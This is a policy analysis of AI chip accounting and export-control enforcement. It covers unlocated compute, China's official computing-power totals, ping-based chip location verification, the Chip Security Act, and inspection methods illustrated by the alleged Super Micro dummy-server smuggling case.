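34 million − 16 million ≈ 18 million H100e without one

The second figure has a 90% interval of 7 to 24 million. Power data support the first figure. Epoch AI puts the combined IT power of its 99 sites at 15.7 gigawatts, or about 1 kilowatt for each of the 16 million H100e, which is plausible for a mixture of H100s and newer chips.

### Known owners, missing addresses

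A dataset's coverage depends heavily on how many sites researchers have studied. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 44% with 86 sites in September 2026. Adding thirteen more sites raised that share by only two percentage points, partly because world capacity was also growing.

Most of the missing chips probably belong to well-known companies. If the five US hyperscalers still own 71% of the world's AI computing power, as they did at the end of 2025, they have about 24 million of the 34 million H100e. Even if they owned every mapped chip, 8 million H100e of their computing power would be missing from the map. The true number is higher because some of the mapped sites belong to other companies, such as xAI.

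The table gives a rough size for each explanation. The rows overlap (a small site in Malaysia belongs in two of them), so they cannot be added up.

| Explanation | Possible size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sites under 100 MW | Many millions of H100e | Hundreds of such sites could exist |
| Countries with little coverage | Up to 9.5 million | 28% of computing power is outside the United States |
| Amazon buildings without visible cooling | Up to about 4.5 million | Amazon's estimated chips, minus its largest mapped site |
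| Retired or broken chips | About 2 million | Assumes 5% fail each year |
| Smuggled chips | 0.7 million, at most about 1.6 million | Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 |
| Chips sold but not installed | 3–8 million | Should already be outside the gap |
| Nvidia's unsold stock | None | Not in the sales count |

Small sites could account for a large part of the gap. At 1 kilowatt per H100e, the missing chips need about 18 gigawatts, enough to fill 600 sites of 30 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. But most data centres run little AI, so small sites are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and some of those may have received new chips since.

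Poor coverage abroad can explain at most about half of the gap. According to customs data, 72% of AI computing power is in the United States, which leaves about 9.5 million H100e for all other countries. Even if none of those chips had a known address, more than 8 million of the missing H100e would still be in the United States. This bound assumes that coverage is 46%, but if coverage were 79%, all the missing chips could be abroad.

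Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which displays Epoch AI's data, had only three Chinese sites among its 86 in September. China's National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, according to a Xinhua report carried by Huanqiu. Several clusters can share a site, but the difference suggests that many Chinese clusters are missing because nobody outside China has mapped them rather than because they are hidden. For the same reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's earlier figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

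Epoch AI's figures imply that Amazon had roughly 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 15% of the world total. The same share of today's installed chips would be about 5.3 million H100e, of which Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 0.8 million. The remaining 4.5 million is a generous upper limit on the number that cannot be located, because Epoch AI has found other Amazon sites through permits and news reports.

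### Chips in transit, in storage or scrapped

Chips awaiting installation should not count towards the gap, because the 46% is a share of deployed capacity. They would matter if an analyst compared capacity at known addresses directly with sales. With a lag of one quarter, about 8 million H100e would be between the factory and a working data centre.

The lag may now be shorter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's fell from three months to about five weeks during 2025, because leaving chips idle costs a lot. If five weeks were typical, about 39 million H100e would be installed rather than 34 million. The number with no known location would then rise to about 23 million, assuming Epoch AI had still located 16 million.

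The number of chips in storage is harder to estimate. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, but none of it counts as sold. Customers also hold stock. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 79,000 chips waiting for power at that time, but its estimates of 520,000 chips owned and 497,000 installed leave only 23,000 uninstalled. The two figures imply that between 4% and 14% of CoreWeave's chips were waiting, and much of that reflects the installation lag.

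Retired chips account for few of the chips that cannot be located, because more than half of the computing power sold by December 2026 was less than a year old. Even if 5% of chips broke down each year and nobody repaired them, only about 5% of the total would be gone. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave scrapped about half of its small 2022 fleet during 2023, but expects the company to retire no chips in 2026 because customers still want older ones.

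Smuggling explains very little of the global gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at the time. That is less than 4% of the 18 million H100e that could not be located in December 2026. The two figures are almost a year apart, but even if another 700,000 H100e had been smuggled in during 2026, smuggled chips would make up less than 8% of the gap.

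### The sum for China

The same 660,000 H100e is a large number for China, which by Epoch AI's figures had obtained only about 1.2 million legally or from its own chipmakers:

1.2 million + 0.66 million = 1.86 million H100e

Smuggled chips are 35% of that. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, assuming the 1.2 million is exact.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk reached almost the same total, 1.82 million H100e, from different components: 460,000 legally imported, 904,000 from Chinese makers and 452,000 smuggled. It also counted about 200,000 H100e from Chinese makers other than Huawei, including Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI.

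### China's official total

China's government publishes its own total. On 21 April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, told a press conference that China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March. One exaflops is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the figure without the number format needed to convert it into chips. A ministry statement of 14 May, carried by China News Service (2026), specifies FP16, or 16-bit numbers.

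An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate:

1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.90 million H100e

An analyst who assumed 8-bit numbers would have got 950,000. The correct conversion is within 3% of the 1.86 million above, but this does not confirm the smuggling estimate, partly because the two figures are for different dates. The 1.86 million is for the end of 2025, when the official total was 1,590 exaflops, or 1.61 million H100e.

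| Date | Official total (16-bit) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 exaflops | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 exaflops | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 exaflops | 2.21 million |

The official series also rises surprisingly fast. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the figure for June 2025 and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 exaflops for the end of that year. The government's year-end figure was 53% higher than the forecast. Xinhua (2026) reports 2,185 exaflops for June 2026, up 177% in a year.

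The official total grew by about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025. Huawei's output for all of 2025 plus half of that year's estimated smuggling comes to 770,000 H100e. Other Chinese chips and earlier purchases could make up the difference, but the rise may also reflect more complete reporting or a broader definition. In April 2026 the ministry was still working to extend its automatic monitoring to all computing power, according to GMT8 Press' *Support the advance research of space computing power technology* (2026).

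The announcements also do not break the total down by chip. The total may include processors that Epoch AI does not count, and may leave out smuggled chips whose owners would rather not report them. It would be too high if operators submitted the makers' headline speeds, which for Nvidia chips can be twice the usual rate. Some of the capacity may also be idle. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, found that use of AI computing centres varied widely, with particular room for improvement at those led by local governments and state-owned platforms.

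The official total can't settle much about smuggling, because the remainder after subtracting other sources of chips depends heavily on which estimates are used. Subtracting Epoch AI's 1.2 million from the March figure leaves 700,000 H100e, while subtracting it from the December figure leaves about 410,000. Using ChinaTalk's 1.36 million for legal and domestic chips instead lowers the December remainder to about 240,000. At the top of ChinaTalk's ranges, legal and domestic chips alone reach 1.67 million, which exceeds the December figure and leaves no room for smuggled chips.

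### Could a state hide a large cluster?

The chips discussed so far are missing mostly because nobody has looked for them, or because those who looked have not published what they found. A cluster that a government wanted to hide would be harder to find.

Hiding 100,000 H100e in one place, using 40,000 B200s, would require about 84 megawatts of IT power. That is roughly four-fifths as much as one building at OpenAI's Abilene site, which has rows of large chillers outside. A new building of that kind would be visible from the moment workers cleared the land. The chips would also cost about $1.9 billion at the price in Megaspeed's contracts, so the purchase should leave financial records.

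A state could avoid some of these traces by using an existing building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that hundreds of ordinary data centres already have more than 10 megawatts of power, and think a state could fairly easily hide the additional cooling that AI chips need. They also mention naval reactors as a source of power off the public grid. The United States has at least 100, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

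Electricity records could help identify data centres, but a foreign analyst would need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Close aerial photographs would require permission to fly over the site, while satellite images require neither that permission nor the utility's cooperation.

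Satellites can find most undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100e. But if a state actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out hidden ones of that size or even of 100,000 H100e, though the larger sites would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

### Twenty small sites instead of one

Splitting the cluster makes each part much harder to see. With twenty sites of 5,000 H100e, each site would need only about 4 megawatts if it used B200s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s would need about 6 megawatts, comparable to the power used by 5,500 American homes, and judge that a state could probably hide each such site if it already had the chips.

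To work together, the sites would then need distributed training, in which chips in different places train one model over long-distance links. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart expected such training to become practical over slower links too, though they describe their reading of the technical literature as cursory. They suggest that a state would accept an arrangement costing 30% more than a single site, but the 30% figure is only illustrative.

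More sites also mean more staff, deliveries and chances for a mistake. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that investigators would find at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a cluster were split evenly across 20 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being detected, the chance of finding at least one would be only 18%. Finding one might lead investigators to the rest through shared suppliers or staff, or it might expose only a twentieth of the cluster. Whistleblowers could be more useful than satellites, because the people working inside a small building know what it contains, even if it looks ordinary from above.

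### Limits from the chip supply

A state cannot hide more chips than it can get, and Koopmanschap and Barten use this constraint to set a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's ownership data covered 20.2 million H100e, of which 15.7 million had a named corporate owner. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around 1 million unaccounted for.

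That limit is less secure for China than for most countries. A country that makes no AI chips and has imported only 50,000 H100e could not hide a cluster of 100,000 H100e unless it had also smuggled some in. But China makes its own chips, and Epoch AI assigns Huawei's to the country as a whole rather than to particular companies, so its data do not show which buildings they are in. The data also stop at the end of 2025, and the world's stock has roughly doubled since.

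Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, though they would also search. They count fewer than 20 factories that make the relevant chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that monitoring production is easier than finding hidden sites. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for chips made before tracking began. Tracking China's new chips would require access to Chinese chip factories as well as TSMC's.

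## Checking a chip's location by its response time

One way to keep track of a chip after it leaves the factory is to send it a message over the internet and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the computer that sent the message. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed using this method to enforce chip export controls. It is usually called delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message sent only to get a reply.

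### Challenge, signature and delay

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with its own secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back.
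3. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied. This proof of identity is called attestation.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be new each time, because otherwise someone could record a chip's reply and play it back from a computer nearer the server. In optical fibre, signals travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the formula is:

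maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a cloud company says that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds:

6 ÷ 2 × 200 = 600 km

Southern China is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Over fibre, a reply from there would take at least:

2,600 × 2 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

Radio or laser signals sent through the air travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fibre, but they would still take more than 17 milliseconds. The chip therefore cannot be in southern China unless someone has copied its key. It could be in Singapore or on Sumatra instead of in Malaysia, because parts of all three are within 600 km.

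The time the chip takes to sign the challenge counts as travel time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. This makes the result less precise but never makes the chip appear closer to the server than it is. Congestion has the same effect, so servers usually take about 20 measurements in a row and use the fastest.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip is within 3,000 km of Singapore. It could be in southern China, or in Malaysia on a slow network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls timing one-sided evidence because whoever runs the machine can add delay but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

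The check is more useful as a test that owners have to pass than as a way of tracking chips. If a chip is where its owner says it is, it should reply quickly at least some of the time. Sending the traffic through another country only makes the reply slower. If a chip repeatedly fails, officials have a reason to ask questions, but they don't yet have evidence of smuggling.

Real replies are slower than the formula assumes, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. An implementation plan that builds on Brass and Aarne's work, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore recommends calibrating the system with landmark servers that ping each other over known distances. These measurements produce a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and holds for about 95% of them. If most replies that take 26 milliseconds come from within 1,300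 km, for example, the system would use 1,300 km as the maximum instead of 2,600 km.

Calibration narrows the search area, but it replaces a physical limit with a statistical one. An unusually direct private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald mention "dark fibre", cable that is not in public use, as one such risk, though it cannot exceed the physical limit. Where permitted and restricted countries are far apart, verifiers can use the physical limit instead and put more landmark servers near the data centres.

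### Several landmarks

A second landmark server can narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the same chip's reply after 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of the city and therefore in Malaysia. Each additional server adds a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Using several landmark servers also protects against false reports from one of them. Someone who controls a server could report a false delay to make a chip appear to be near it. The implementation plan favours a method that Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, which stays accurate even if some servers are faulty or compromised.

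In published tests on ordinary computer networks, location estimates were off by around 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers and by a similar distance in the United States with 450. Accuracy also depends on how the servers are spaced. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmark servers, but an older V100, whose nearest honest landmark was farther away, only to within 298 km.

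The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km) and says this is enough to tell countries apart almost perfectly. That is reasonable for telling Malaysia from China. But half of all errors are larger than the median, and the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so an error not much larger than the median could put a chip on the wrong side. The method may also be less accurate in Southeast Asia than in the European and US tests, because in regions with less developed networks, traffic between two places in the same country may pass through another country, which adds delay.

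Even at its most accurate, response timing would not identify the building a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a second-hand accuracy figure of about 20 miles (32 km), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A system with that accuracy could not detect a Malaysian company moving servers to a neighbour's data centre.

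### Satellite positioning and reported addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, but according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. An outdoor antenna would get around the walls, and Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, which are harder to fake. But an antenna only reveals its own position, and the chips could be somewhere else. The implementation plan therefore treats satellite positioning as a supplement, mainly for data centres near a border.

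Internet (IP) addresses are the easiest evidence to collect, and services such as video streaming already use them to guess a user's country. But traffic from a chip in China can go through a computer in Malaysia and appear to come from there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes response times as harder to fake than IP addresses or the equipment's own GPS and radio-tag reports.

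### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay check already works on the H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's public cloud, so a landmark network may not need its own hardware.

In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described optional software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it. By May 2026 the software, called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available and free. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

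The announcement gives no start date or list of chip models, according to Voltgrid News, and no penalty for companies that do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the roughly 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells it had shipped outside China by October 2025.

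It is also unclear how the software establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it uses communication delays, as the Nvidia official had said a year earlier. But Nvidia's detailed description, published in May, does not mention timing. It describes a daily integrity check, in which the chip signs data about its configuration and an Nvidia service compares the data with the expected values. Customers can view their chips grouped by the site where they enrolled them. With only that information, auditors would have strong proof of a chip's identity but would have to trust the customer about its location.

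Even with response-time checks, Nvidia would still be selling the chips, running the servers and supplying the evidence for government audits. BIS could rely less on Nvidia by running some of the landmark servers itself or having an independent company run them.

### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne's estimates, which Avellar and Grunewald still use, are under $1 million to develop the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The second figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each:

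100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes in the quarter to October 2026. But the estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that fail the check. If a system tested 1 million chips a week and network trouble made 0.1% of the chips in their declared locations fail, investigators would have 1,000 false alarms a week. The implementation plan would reduce these by flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. That helps with brief faults, but a permanently slow connection could make every chip in a data centre fail.

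### Chips that cannot or do not reply

A chip can reply only when it is installed, powered and connected, so the check does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse. The Megaspeed case shows how much this limit could matter. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped shipments to Megaspeed after it was not allowed to open certain boxes at one site. A landmark server could not have identified what was in those boxes either.

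A reporting deadline would make a missing report more informative. Megaspeed had made most of its purchases by mid-May 2025. If every chip had been required to report within 90 days of delivery, Nvidia would have had a list of those that had not reported by about mid-August, months before Bloomberg found the gap of 50,000 chips. The list would not have shown whether the chips were in storage or in China, but investigators would have known which serial numbers to look for. A deadline like this requires a registry of where each chip should be and who owns it.

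Some owners have good reasons to keep chips offline, such as protecting secret work. A smuggler can also disconnect them. In both cases a landmark server gets no response, so someone would have to inspect the site to find out why the chips are offline.

The check also depends on the key staying secret, because it locates whatever computer can sign with that key. If someone extracted the key from a chip in China and put it in a computer in Malaysia, that computer could give the right reply at the right speed. Most AI chips cannot communicate with a landmark server directly, so the ordinary processor in the chip's own server has to relay their messages. Under the implementation plan, this processor should only pass on messages the AI chip has signed, and must never be able to copy the chip's key or use it remotely.

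For rented chips without access to attestation, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses a physical fingerprint instead of a key, but acknowledges that the guarantees are weaker. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes using 5G mobile networks. It points out that in recent smuggling cases, investigators had to reconstruct routes from shipping and payment records months or years later because the chips reported nothing.

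Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, though it can monitor the older Hoppers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 were older than Blackwell, so attestation would not cover them. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend attestation to Hoppers, but the company could not make people who already have smuggled chips install the software.

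### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The requirement would apply 180 days after the bill became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

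In June 2026 Huizenga offered a slower version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with an assessment of which mechanisms are feasible and what they would cost. It sets these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- The Commerce Department reports to Congress within 210 days.
- It proposes a rule within 270 days.
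- It issues the final rule within one year.
- It reviews the need for stronger mechanisms within two years, and then annually for three more years.

The rule must make it possible to verify whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. It does not have to use delay checks, because the amendment also accepts regular on-site audits and regular statements from US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Germany might only have to certify its inventory, while a Malaysian cloud company might have to undergo delay checks.

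The amendment covers only data-centre chips, and it applies when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would therefore appear to be exempt until someone re-exports or transfers them. Commerce could waive the requirements if they harmed US competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

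Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user and require companies to supply the information. This power may be among the most useful, because officials need such a registry to interpret a missing reply. Commerce may also require companies to report chips that fail the check, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed the act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to agree to include it in the final bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

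As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, which congressional leaders have not released. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little in the negotiations. If the Act keeps the June deadlines and becomes law at the end of December, the report to Congress would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year.

### Objections and replies

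The most serious technical objection is that a mechanism for checking a chip remotely could also be used to attack it. Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned the company over possible backdoors after American politicians began demanding location checks.

Supporters reply that a landmark server needs only a signed message and its delay, not access to the customer's data or the ability to turn the chip off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. This overstates the protection in the June amendment. Nothing in the amendment may be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or to meaningfully weaken a chip's security, but the amendment does not ban such features.

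Nvidia's software partly answers the objection. The program that runs on customers' machines cannot change their settings, and because it is open source, customers can check what data it sends. But that is little evidence that stronger mechanisms Commerce might require later would be safe. Under the amendment, the department must examine whether those would create new vulnerabilities.

Even if the location check has no technical flaw, foreign customers might buy from Huawei because they believe that Washington can track American chips. Transformer notes that Chinese chips remain far behind in quality and scale, which limits this risk for now. Customers would also have a reason to accept location checks if proof of location made it easier to get a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his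 company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved. He also worried that the new US rules would slow down honest buyers. The June amendment calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which could make customers more willing to accept them.

In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the cost and timetable of the tracking requirements, which they called "burdensome", and asked for a feasibility review before Congress legislated. Other critics said 180 days was too short because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied that the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's chips. He said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that, based on his experience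 as a firmware engineer at Intel, the update would not be much work.

The June amendment gives the industry much of what it asked for. It puts the assessment first, allows a year for the rule and says that Commerce need not require physical changes to hardware. Nvidia has also weakened the claim that location checks are infeasible by making its software compulsory for some customers, though it has not yet published any measure of the software's accuracy.

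Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that knowing a chip's location is not enough, because it does not show who is using the chip. This is correct, and better timing would not change it. But it is a reason to add checks on customers and workloads rather than replace location checks, because a chip that someone has moved to China is still worth finding.

Well-resourced smugglers might also defeat the check. Avellar and Grunewald accept this but argue that a check is still worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. Many alleged smugglers relied on false papers and relabelled boxes, which would not help them produce a quick, signed reply from Malaysia. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be much harder than faking paperwork, although nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost.

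Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks only make sense if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. Since then, the US government has licensed H200 sales to China and tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Because of the licensed sales, officials who locate an H200 in Shenzhen would have to check that chip against export licences.

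## Inspecting sites and tracing individual chips

A landmark server gets no reply from a chip that is still in its box or disconnected, so someone has to examine the paperwork, the site or the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe five ways to do this that they think could be in use within about a year.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export papers | Low | Not invasive | Staff time, some of which software could save |
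| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, because of travel and labour |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up | Lower than a visit |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit |
| Request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | No travel, but secure storage and trained staff near the site |

A "high" rating means state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smuggling brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. A sophisticated actor could evade a "medium" check, and an actor with moderate resources could defeat a "low" check alone. The ratings are the authors' judgement and do not come from tests.

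### Export papers

For a random sample of chips, an auditor checks that the parties, quantities and destinations on the export licence match those on the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's end-use statement. The auditor then uses the shipping and warehouse records to check that the goods moved as declared. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this reading on an online platform, which BIS would have to build.

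They would limit the check to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because liability is hard to establish once a reseller is involved. That leaves out one of the two smuggling routes in the CNAS model, the one in which shell companies buy from resellers. Forged papers could also defeat the check. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the conspirators produced false leases to suggest that Company-1, the Southeast Asian pass-through company, had enough data-centre space for its servers. An auditor would have had to contact the landlord to find out whether the leases were real.

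### On-site inspection

Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of everyone who will accompany them. At the site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to BIS. They also look at the operator's equipment database, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and report any discrepancies.

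Inspectors need a record of which chips should be at a site, but even without one, a visit can reveal a large diversion. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and its only data centre has room for 500, inspectors have good reason to investigate.

BIS already makes such visits, which it calls end-use checks. Its specialists choose which shipments to check, and an officer visits the buyer and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both beforehand. Advance notice gives operators time to find the right machines, but also lets dishonest ones stage them.

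### The dummy servers

The Super Micro indictment describes two staged inspections. As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held its shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say Chang, the manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, then arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

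For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already in China. The whole scheme used thousands of dummies, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the auditor was elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by Company-1, and that the broker Sun sent photographs and videos of the dummies instead.

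Some of the same dummies reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection in December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, then packed the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Avellar and Grunewald report that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

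According to TechRadar, BIS had already told Super Micro that Company-1 was diverting servers, and it put a hold on the company's shipments after the inspection. The staging seems to have fooled the company's auditor but not the government. Sun has pleaded guilty, but the details remain allegations against Liaw and Chang.

### Making the chip prove its identity

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet against the names submitted beforehand, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works.

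The strongest test is attestation, in which the inspector switches on the server and each chip proves its identity by signing a new random number with its key, as in a response-time check. The inspector then checks whether that chip is on the list of those sold to the company. A dummy has no key to sign with, and a key can't be peeled off and moved like a label. Because attestation takes longer than reading a label, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation.

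The inspector must also make sure the reply comes from the machine in the room. A fake server with a network connection could forward the random number to the real server in China and pass back that server's signature. Disconnecting the machine from outside networks during the test would prevent this, and timing the reply could expose it.

Equipment in storage is harder to test. An inspector could ask staff to unpack a few eight-chip servers and plug them in. But a 72-chip rack needs liquid cooling and more power than most warehouses can provide.

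### Cameras and guided walkthroughs

Fixed cameras can watch a site between visits. Each camera should be in view of another that would record any tampering. A cryptographic certificate stored in the camera lets the auditor identify which device the video comes from, and the camera adds the time and location. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with such certificates but could not confirm that it also records time and location.

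The main threat is AI-generated video that replaces the live feed. Auditors can make this harder by controlling the encrypted connection and making unexpected requests to the staff. Laser scanners around the racks, a method from nuclear inspection, would force a smuggler to fool another system at the same time. However, a camera pointed at a closed server cannot show whether it contains working chips.

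A video walkthrough can give the auditor a closer look. An employee carries the camera, and the auditor decides where to go, which server to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor may also ask the employee to hold up a newly issued code to prove that the video is live. Walkthroughs suit sites where fixed cameras are impractical, or cases where another check has raised suspicions. In August 2025 the auditor relied on pictures from Sun. An auditor who had chosen servers and had them opened on camera would have had a much better chance of noticing the dummies.

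### Calling in a chip by its serial number

Inspectors can have a few chips sent to them instead of travelling to the site. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check for replicas and swapped serial numbers, then send the chips back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

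The short deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country. This evidence is not conclusive, because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, and a smuggler with a cooperative customer might get one chip back in time. Doing this for every request, and getting past customs officers at both ends each time, would be much harder. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, to reduce the risk that someone ships the chip from another country.

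The registry does not exist yet. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist proposed that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. These notices would supply most of the information the registry needs. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

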